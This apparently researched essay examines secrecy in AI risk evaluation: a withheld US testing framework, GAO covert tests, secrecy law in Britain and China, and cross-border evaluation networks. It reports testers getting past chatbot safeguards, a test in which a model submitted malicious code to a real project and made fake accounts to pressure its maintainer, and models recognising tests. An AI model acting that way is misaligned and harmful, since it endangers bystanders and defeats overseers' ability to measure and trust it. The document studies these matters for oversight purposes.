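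The halt did not cover everything the centre worked on. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of how risky AI models are in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre. Such a test is useful to other evaluators, but it does not replace the government's own findings about particular models.

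### Thirty withheld records

The agencies finished their voluntary AI testing framework on time but did not publish it. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that the leading companies had not seen the details before the White House arranged a briefing for them. Companies not invited to the briefing would have to decide whether to join without seeing the framework.

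Some senators objected that month. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) called for a public framework based on legislation, so that companies and their customers would know the rules. The senators also asked for an unclassified explanation of current policy within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". This format would also suit a risk assessment, because the government can put the few dangerous details in the annex and publish the rest.

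Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gives the group's reasons: the administration had punished AI companies before and was now choosing which companies could release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. This account goes further than the order, which forbids agencies to treat the scheme as a licence. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials follow the order unless they can read the framework.

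The lawsuit seemed to work at first. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, although Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The group then agreed to narrow its request to four subjects: the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

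On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index, which lists the grounds for withholding each record.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, cybersecurity statute, privilege |
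| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security, cybersecurity statute, commercial confidentiality |

None of these records appears to be the benchmark itself. Protect Democracy asked for the rules of the scheme, not the hacking tasks, so the danger of publishing the tasks is not a reason to refuse its request.

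The government's case for withholding information is strongest for the 28 messages, which identify organisations cleared to use a powerful hacking model before its release. Attackers might well want that list. The government said it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national-security purposes. Companies would probably share less if they expected competitors to read those lists. However, the criteria for becoming a trusted partner are not public either, and publishing them would reveal no customers.

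It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework must stay secret. The government wrote that disclosing the classified material could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", and some passages may well describe what the NSA can do. But a framework for companies presumably also covers ordinary matters such as whom to contact, how long a review takes and who keeps the model safe in the meantime. The law requires the government to release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the government to state what proportion of each mixed document was secret, and the government replied that it could not separate anything.

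The other grounds for withholding the framework are also open to question. One is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps companies' submissions confidential to encourage them to tell the government about threats. That protection suits company information, such as a customer list, better than a policy that officials wrote themselves. The privilege claim covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. Protection for deliberation normally applies to advice given before a decision rather than to the decision itself, and the White House had already called the framework final. Presidential communications have broader protection, so this part of the claim may be stronger.

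The government withheld the draft executive order only because it was privileged, and did not claim that releasing it would endanger national security. This is an ordinary claim, since officials need to be able to ask lawyers for candid advice. But the government also said the draft was its only record on the scheme's legal authority. The published order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute, so the public still has no specific account of the scheme's legal basis.

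The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November. A judge in such a case can read the records privately and order the government to release some or all of them, but judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

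### One agency on both sides of the test

The FAS memo objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its errors. The memo's summary overstates the NSA's control by calling it the body that sets the standard. The memo later explains that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for the benchmark, and that several other offices advise. But all of these belong to one administration, and agencies that rely on the NSA's knowledge of hacking may share its blind spots.

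If the benchmark overstates a model's ability, its developer delays a release for nothing and government staff waste their time. If it understates that ability, a dangerous model may reach the public without the extra precautions. The developer has an incentive to challenge a false alarm, even if it cannot see the tasks. But it benefits from a mistaken pass, and everyone else lacks the evidence to challenge one. Under secrecy, underestimates are therefore likely to go uncorrected more often than overestimates.

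Developers also can't check whether the NSA treats them alike. If it gave one company's model ten attempts at each task and another's only one, two equally capable models could easily end up on opposite sides of the line, as in the invented test. The companies could discover this only if the government told them how many attempts their models got and let them compare the numbers. The FAS memo warns that companies may stop volunteering their models if they cannot see whether the process is fair.

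The order does allow agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could prevent some of these problems without publication. The FAS memo also proposes using outside assessors with security clearances. The government's best reply is that the NSA knows far more about hacking than almost any outsider, and that every additional reader could leak the tasks. But keeping the work inside government is also a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that a federal collection of sensitive details about AI models and software flaws would attract attackers.

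### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

While the administration was withholding its framework, another part of the US government published tests of American models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for Congress and does not answer to the president. In spring 2026, its staff posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, publicly released on 18 November, reports that all four gave information that could help an attacker, each in under 12 hours.

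GAO disclosed much of its method. It chose the platforms from usage statistics and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, an explosive device or an attack on the electrical grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that GAO had decided to end each test when the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews. It counted a plan as viable if someone could probably carry it out with the information provided, though it built nothing and could not verify every step.

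The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) withheld the prompts and the details of the attacks from its test of AI platforms. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, gave safety as the reason, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO also refers to the platforms by letter in the individual results, so readers do not know which platform received which scenario.

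The most useful detail for other evaluators is how GAO's staff got past the safeguards. Brinsa reports that they began with prewritten prompts from published research and government standards, and that these prompts failed on all four platforms. The staff then improvised, using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", and succeeded on all four. An evaluator who had stopped after the prewritten prompts would have reported that the safeguards held. Readers can learn this without seeing any of the prompts that worked.

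One success per platform is enough for the tests to show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they do. By the Clopper–Pearson method, one success in one test is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, so nobody could use the results to rank the companies even if GAO had named the platform behind each letter. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic disputed the comparison between models.

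The tests also do not measure how much AI helps an attacker. GAO says that the platforms combined existing information into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. That comparison does not come from an uplift study, because all four tests used an AI platform and none was run without one.

GAO published the companies' replies with its findings, revealing a disagreement about how to score the test. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or about 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO judged whether the test as a whole had produced a viable plan. Both results can be correct, because an attacker may need only a few bad answers, or may combine many that look harmless individually. GAO's measure is better for judging the danger, while OpenAI's is more useful for finding answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

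All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring. GAO's results cannot confirm or refute that. GAO could rerun the same tests on newer models, but outsiders cannot, because GAO withheld the prompts.

GAO was able to publish partly because its staff used ordinary accounts, without the companies' knowledge, and had signed no agreement that let a developer remove passages. But they saw only what a customer sees. CAISI can test unreleased models, which is far more useful for preventing harm, but it depends on the companies for access and on the administration for permission to publish.

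### Britain

Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, government employees and contractors commit a crime if they make a damaging disclosure about defence or international relations without permission. Members of the intelligence services can commit a crime by disclosing almost anything about their work. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI, which is part of a government department, but allows it to refuse requests on grounds of national security or commercial harm. Officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure before most of these refusals, but not for information from the intelligence services, which has an absolute exemption.

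The UK therefore differs from the United States in 2026 mainly in practice. UK AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview and its findings on token budgets, which concern the same kind of ability as the classified American benchmark. If these publications help attackers at all, they probably help them much less than they help other evaluators, who can use them to set better limits in their own tests.

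This does not prove that the Americans could safely publish everything. UK AISI may keep its most sensitive tests secret, and a reader cannot know how many there are. It also leaves gaps in the results it does publish, such as the average number of steps, which Epoch AI needed for its index. That average seems unlikely to help anyone attack a computer. UK AISI may have had a reason for leaving it out, or may not have expected anyone to need it.

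### China

Chinese secrecy law is broader and vaguer. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology and economic development as well as defence and diplomacy. The revision added rules for "work secrets", information held by official bodies that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if it leaked. A researcher at a state university or laboratory may find it hard to predict how officials will classify a finding such as a model's ability to attack power stations. The safest course is to ask permission or not to publish, so the law can discourage publication even where it does not forbid it.

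The Data Security Law of 2021 adds controls on data that officials consider important to national security, the economy or the public interest. An AI evaluation that used records from a hospital network or an electricity company could fall under it. The researchers might still be able to publish their scores and procedure, but not the data that others would need to check them.

Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 apply more directly to hacking research. A company that learns of a security flaw in its product has two days to report it to the industry ministry. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a repair is available, exaggerate its danger, or release tools designed to exploit it. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Researchers in other countries also normally wait for a repair, but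 under these rules the Chinese state learns of the flaw before the public does and controls who else may hear of it.

These rules plainly cover a flaw that an AI model finds in ordinary software. It is less clear whether they cover a jailbreak of the model itself, because they were written for conventional network products. A cautious Chinese evaluator might treat a jailbreak as a reportable flaw and delay publication, while another might publish at once.

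China is more open than the United States about the pass mark for chatbot safety tests. In February 2024 a national standards committee published security requirements for chatbots and similar services. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. But the tests mostly cover forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. The pass mark is also much less sensitive than a threshold for dangerous abilities, because it reveals little to foreign governments about what Chinese intelligence agencies can do.

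Some Chinese research on the most serious risks is also public. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a long report on tests of named Chinese and foreign models for risks including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Chinese law clearly allows some research of this kind to be published, but outsiders cannot know what the laboratory or its reviewers left out.

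## What changes when the research crosses borders?

Researchers who collaborate across borders must obey the secrecy rules of every country and company involved. Each partner can refuse to release its own material, so a joint report normally contains only what the strictest partner allows. It may contain even less, because figures that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined.

### A test with three partners

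Suppose the invented American developer asks a British and a Japanese government institute to help test its model. It contributes its 60 laboratory questions and the special training it used to bring out the model's full ability. It explains the training to the British institute under an agreement that forbids passing the explanation on, so the Japanese institute never learns how the training worked.

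The British institute adds 20 questions based on intelligence about a foreign weapons programme, and it is not allowed to show those questions to either partner. The Japanese institute adds 20 based on a chemical company's accident records. The company lets government institutes, but not other companies, read the records, so the developer is not allowed to see the Japanese questions.

The British institute then runs all 100 questions, using a secure computer that hides the restricted ones from the developer.

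| Questions | Solved | Score | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's 60 | 33 | 55% | All three partners |
| The Japanese institute's 20 | 9 | 45% | The two institutes |
| The British institute's 20 | 15 | 75% | The British institute |
| All 100 | 57 | 57% | The British institute |

The British institute has to keep both its questions and its score of 15 secret. But if the partners publish the other two scores and the total, anyone can calculate the British score (57 − 33 − 9 = 15). So they have to withhold one of those figures too. If they withhold the total, British secrecy prevents them from publishing the joint result they set out to produce.

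Readers then see that the model solved 42 of 80 questions, or 52.5%, which is below the developer's threshold of 60%. They don't see that it solved 75% of the 20 questions that may be the best guide to a real weapons programme. With so few questions, the 95% range for that score runs from 51% to 91%, so it does not prove that the model is above the threshold, but it would be a good reason to test further.

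The partners also struggle to check each other's work. The developer can check the marking of 60 questions. The Japanese institute can check 80, but cannot judge whether the training brought out the model's full ability. Only the British institute can examine everything, but it cannot fully explain its verdict to anyone else.

Publishing separately would help a little, because each partner could release whatever its own rules and agreements allowed, and readers could combine the reports. The partners would still have to agree on which totals to leave out.

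### What allies could share

Governments can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a rule for how the British and American institutes, which are closest to the leading developers, should deal with partner institutes elsewhere.

Officials would ask whether information that seems useful to share is a company secret or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, they would share it. If either is yes, they would keep it from the wider group for now, though they might still give it to one trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they would decide case by case.

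| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray area" | Detailed evaluation methods, unfinished research, forecasts, test results shared after a model's release |
| High trust | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

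Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the gray area because sharing them would let more institutes run the tests, but a leak could help someone bring out the dangerous abilities the tests are meant to detect. The institutes also depend on companies' goodwill, and a company with no legal duty to cooperate may stop giving them information if they share too much.

"Detailed evaluation methods" is too broad a category to be very useful in practice. In the hypothetical developer's test, the answer to both of Thurnherr's questions is clearly no for the number of test questions, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashed runs, so these details belong with the no-brainers. The special training is a company secret and belongs in the high-trust group. Only the 60 test questions themselves are hard to place. An official who treated the whole method as one item might withhold all of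 it because of the training. Thurnherr accepts that later work should split the categories more finely.

Sharing methods can also do harm even if nothing leaks. Thurnherr mentions the danger of a research "monoculture", in which institutes stop duplicating each other's work and all rely on the same approach, but leaves it out of the two questions. The danger deserves more weight, because reviewers who share an assumption tend to miss the same flaws. An institute that wants an independent check could ask a partner to design its own test before they exchange methods.

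### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers countries that, unlike allies, do not want each other to succeed, chiefly the United States and China. The two governments have done little together on AI, but researchers in the two countries have collaborated a good deal. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their work has no foreign co-author.

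Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues check four areas of joint AI safety research for four dangers. Such research could speed up AI development everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do damage.

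| Area | Main dangers | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors see hardware or security systems, or a partner builds in a hidden weakness | Checks can cover only claims that both sides already know |
| Shared protocols | Governments bend the standards to their own advantage | Protocols mostly write down common knowledge |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computing power for something else or tampers with it | General testing software gives little away |
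| Evaluations | Elicitation techniques improve a rival's models, and tests reveal knowledge of weapons or hacking | Partners can choose less sensitive subjects, such as biased answers |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. They use "verification" to mean confirming or refuting a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It need not uncover anything new. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over and observe each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

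Evaluations are harder partly because elicitation techniques can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Someone trying to create a dangerous ability could also use a good test of that ability to measure their progress.

Bucknall and colleagues rank only the risks of working together, not the benefits, and they don't advise rivals to avoid joint evaluations. Many known errors in AI risk assessments concern how people ran, scored or interpreted tests, so rivals who shared only protocols might agree on how to report a test and still be unable to find what was wrong with it. Thurnherr also co-wrote the Bucknall paper, so its similar view of elicitation is not independent support for the three-group proposal.

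### The network of government institutes

The main international network of government testing institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

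The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. In the first, in autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the model Llama 3.1 405B standard tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The network reported that they recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. They used two testing platforms, one British and one Singaporean. None of the material was sensitive, so the three teams could compare their settings freely and discuss how these affected the results.

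The second exercise, in early 2025, revealed larger differences. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested the openly available models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Its partners helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, some of which asked for help with crimes or breaches of privacy. Another AI model, and then people who knew the language, judged whether each answer was acceptable.

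The AI judge's marks differed from the human marks on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI judge had marked the answer as safe because of the warning. Automatic marking therefore probably made the models look safer than they were.

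Errors of that size could change a comparison between models. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, a gap of 11.4 points. If all the disagreements in Japanese had gone the same way, automatic marking would have shifted a model's score by more than that.

Countries also disagreed about what counted as harm. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there and the prompt did not test for infringement. A tester working in only one country could easily have missed this.

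Vij and colleagues published the prompts, the scoring rules and a list of limitations, including that most results came from a single run. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with a slightly different computing set-up, to see whether the change in set-up affected the results. The report does not identify which model got which results, as was also the case in the later exercise on hacking.

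That later exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The United States did not take part. Seah and colleagues covered hacking, fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and analysed bugs in the virtual machines used for the hacking tests.

### Who ran the tests

A test involving ten institutes does not provide ten independent checks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses published documents to identify what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

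Kenya's part grew from marking and analysing Swahili answers in the second exercise to designing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But the leading institutes' tools scored Kenya's tasks, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Canada is a wealthy country, so a lack of national wealth cannot fully explain this. The documents do not show whether the Kenyan and Canadian institutes chose these roles or had no alternative.

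An institute that marks answers using someone else's guide is less likely to notice mistakes in the guide than mistakes in the marks. In the third exercise, automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya could examine the Swahili results, but India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member of the network.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have clear rights to publish. They acknowledge that their main finding, that evaluators with little control over computing and funding have little independence, follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests. Their recommendation is still sound, because the repeat runs by Japan and Australia check Singapore's results better than rescoring Singapore's own run would.

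### The methods the network agreed on

After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network's members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. They did not settle what to share when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The United States was one of those members, and a few months later its testing centre stopped publishing reports on leading models.

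*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and science ministry (ISED), gives the Canadian institute's answer to the open question. It recommends publishing as much as possible by default, partly so that other researchers can find flaws. It would withhold dangerous questions, the details of successful attacks on a model, and enough of the test material to stop developers from training on all of it. If an evaluator has to hide a set of questions, it should still publish how it created and validated them, with general information about their content and perhaps some invented examples.

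The Canadian proposal would let an evaluator send successful methods of bypassing safeguards to member institutes over a secure channel, whereas Thurnherr would have officials consider carefully before sharing any detailed method of bringing out dangerous abilities. Which approach is better probably depends on how well the receiving institute protects its files, which neither proposal measures.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. Much of the advice in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) would prevent the kinds of error found in the joint tests. The advice includes checking automatic marking against human judgements on a sample of answers, and recording every change made while refining a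 test, with the reason and the effect.

The guidance also says that evaluators should always score different models' answers by the same rules, but that they need not always give the models the same prompts, although people often think a fair comparison requires it. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so identical prompts can hide what the second model can do.

The document covers only tests that a computer can mark, and most of these measure ability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by specialists, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out how to interpret results, including how to get from a score to a judgement about risk. NAAIMES reasonably chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and its members plan to turn to agents next. For now, the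 agreed methods leave out much of what evaluators need to assess the most serious dangers.

### The export order of June 2026

Export controls require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go to foreign countries or foreign people. In many countries, researchers who work with foreign colleagues already have to check lists of controlled items and sanctioned people. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two finished AI models.

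On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to ensure that it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

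The government did not explain the danger in its letter. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had other evidence. But if officials do not explain a risk assessment even to the developer, nobody outside the government can check it for errors.

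Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

The order lasted only 18 days, but it showed how hard it is for foreign evaluators to plan a long study when their access to a model may end within hours. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Read literally, the order barred the institute's British staff from using the model again, even to check their own results. If methods are published, a partner that loses access to one model can still test another with the tasks and settings it has already downloaded.

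### Two accounts of one test

UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in July, after the restrictions had ended. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted. In October, the institute and Anthropic each published an account, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

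UK AISI replayed the scenario to look for the cause. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When the testers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm seems unlikely to explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may come from recognising the test.

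The test gave the model internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so nobody can infer from it how often the model would do the same with those safeguards on. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The two organisations had different reasons to slant their accounts. UK AISI had run a test that affected a stranger's project, and could have blamed the model. Anthropic, which had built the model, could have blamed the test, so its harsh description of its own product is more convincing. A joint report would have needed wording that both could accept, and readers might have learned less about where each side saw the problem.

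UK AISI and Anthropic were not fully independent of each other, because UK AISI relies on the company for access to its unreleased models. The maintainer of the software project could have provided a third view.

### Why the scientific panels need published evidence

Governments also try to reach a common view of AI risk by asking scientists to summarise the evidence. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues took advice from a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The writers had full discretion over the content and describe the report as a synthesis of existing research.

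An international group of writers can make little use of secret evidence. An adviser from one country is not allowed to read another's classified files, and many of the writers work at universities or non-profits. Even if a few of them saw a secret result, they could not show it to the rest, and a government that distrusted the conclusion would have no source to check.

One of the report's main findings is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Where a company has withheld its test questions and elicitation methods, Bengio and colleagues can report its decision but can't tell readers whether the danger was real or the test was too weak to exclude it. Company representatives who commented on a draft of the report may know the answer, but the writers can't cite information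 the companies won't publish.

The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The advisory body that recommended such a panel wanted a yearly survey of what AI can do, its opportunities and risks, and what remains uncertain. Because the panel serves every member state, it is even less able to rely on material that some of them may not see. Bucknall and colleagues think reviewing published research is a promising way for rivals to cooperate, because nobody has to disclose anything new.

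This makes the panels useful for settling what the public evidence supports, but that evidence is not a representative sample of all the evidence. When a country classifies its most worrying test results, the international summary omits them too, and other governments may underestimate the danger. Secret results could also be reassuring, in which case the summary would overstate the danger, and the panels cannot tell which way it errs.

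### Review before publication

Some researchers want governments to agree to restrict certain research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how countries could enforce a proposed agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can develop it safely. The agreement would restrict research on algorithms as well as limiting chips, because better algorithms would let developers achieve more with the chips they had.

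One of the 28 possible measures Scher lists is review before publication. Organisations and researchers whose permitted work came close to the forbidden kind would have to send their results to an international authority before publishing. The authority would check that the work was legal, perhaps using automated classifiers. Scher cites as precedents the American laws that restrict nuclear weapon designs and let the government keep patent applications secret. In an informal ranking of twelve measures for organisations already under supervision, Scher puts review before publication eighth, well behind resident auditors and automated code checks.

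Scher cites an estimate that researchers used the computing power of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models. Inspectors could not reliably find experiments that small. Stopping publication would at least keep a successful idea from reaching everyone else. But a secret project would not submit its results for review, so the burden would fall mainly on people who obeyed the rules.

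How much the agreement reduces scrutiny depends on which research it forbids, and Scher deliberately leaves that open. UK AISI found that a larger token limit lets a model complete much longer hacking tasks. This is a warning to other evaluators, but it is also useful to anyone who wants to get more out of a model, so a reviewer could reasonably treat it as safety research or as forbidden capabilities research.

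Blocking such findings could weaken the agreement. Another of Scher's measures is testing models for unexplained gains in ability, which might reveal that someone is breaking the rules. Testers who could not read about each other's elicitation techniques would be more likely to miss those gains.

Scher warns that governments could misuse the measures to suppress legitimate research. If papers were reviewed before publication, a government might delay one that embarrassed its leading AI company, and outsiders would not know it existed. The authority could reduce this danger by publishing the number of papers it blocked and its general reasons, and by letting researchers appeal to reviewers from other countries. It would also need a deadline after which researchers could publish without an answer, because otherwise a reviewer could suppress a paper by never replying.

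## When does publishing a method do harm?

Companies and governments that withhold a method usually argue that publishing it would do harm. In AI risk research, publication can do harm in four ways. Test questions can end up in the training data for future models. Models can learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Attackers can learn from weapons-related tasks and answers. Competitors or rival states can use a testing technique to build better AI.

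### Test questions in the training data

A model that has trained on a test's questions can get an inflated score. Researchers call this contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to measure benchleaking in four openly available Chinese models. The researchers gave each model questions from 20 standard tests and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the input, along with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of a well-known programming test in this way, including a spelling mistake in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, marking every leaked question wrong.

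| Model | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction is harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without the leak. It cut ERNIE's score on the programming test from 100 to less than 4, though the model could surely have written some of those short programs itself. But the researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and its answer completely, so they probably missed some that it had partly memorised. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 16.6 points.

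*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) avoids this problem with a controlled experiment. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete tests. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on those tests. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 18.7 points higher than the first, so training on the tests gave more than half the benefit of a clean training set 80 times as large.

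Suppose the invented developer posts its 60 laboratory questions online, and its next model memorises the answers to 20 of them. If the model is otherwise no better than the last one, it solves 55% of the remaining 40, or 22. Its total is then 42 out of 60, or 70%, which crosses the 60% threshold. This false alarm may delay a useful product but endangers nobody. Contamination is more dangerous in a test of safe behaviour. If the questions were requests for help with a crime, and the model had learned to refuse only those 20, its score would be inflated in the same way and it would look safer than it is. Both studies used tests of ability, so they don't show how large that error would be.

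All four developers in the first study could read the same public tests, yet two of their models lost less than two points. Publication makes contamination possible, but how much occurs depends on how carefully developers filter their training data, and evaluators cannot control that.

### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

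A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on the belief. Anthropic looked inside the same model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It reported such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) finds the company's wording confusing and objects that Anthropic says little about which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

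None of these figures shows how much of the awareness comes from published tests, and there is some evidence for other causes. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. The paper also cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being tested purely because of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to make it more capable. The model had already been trained on much of the internet, so published tests may also have contributed.

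Unrealistic tests are another likely cause of models' awareness that they are being tested. UK AISI built a test set-up for programming agents that models could barely distinguish from real use, according to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* (2026). Any remaining awareness would have to come from the task itself. A model may well become suspicious if someone leaves it alone with an unlocked account and an obvious reason to misuse it, even if it has never read about that test.

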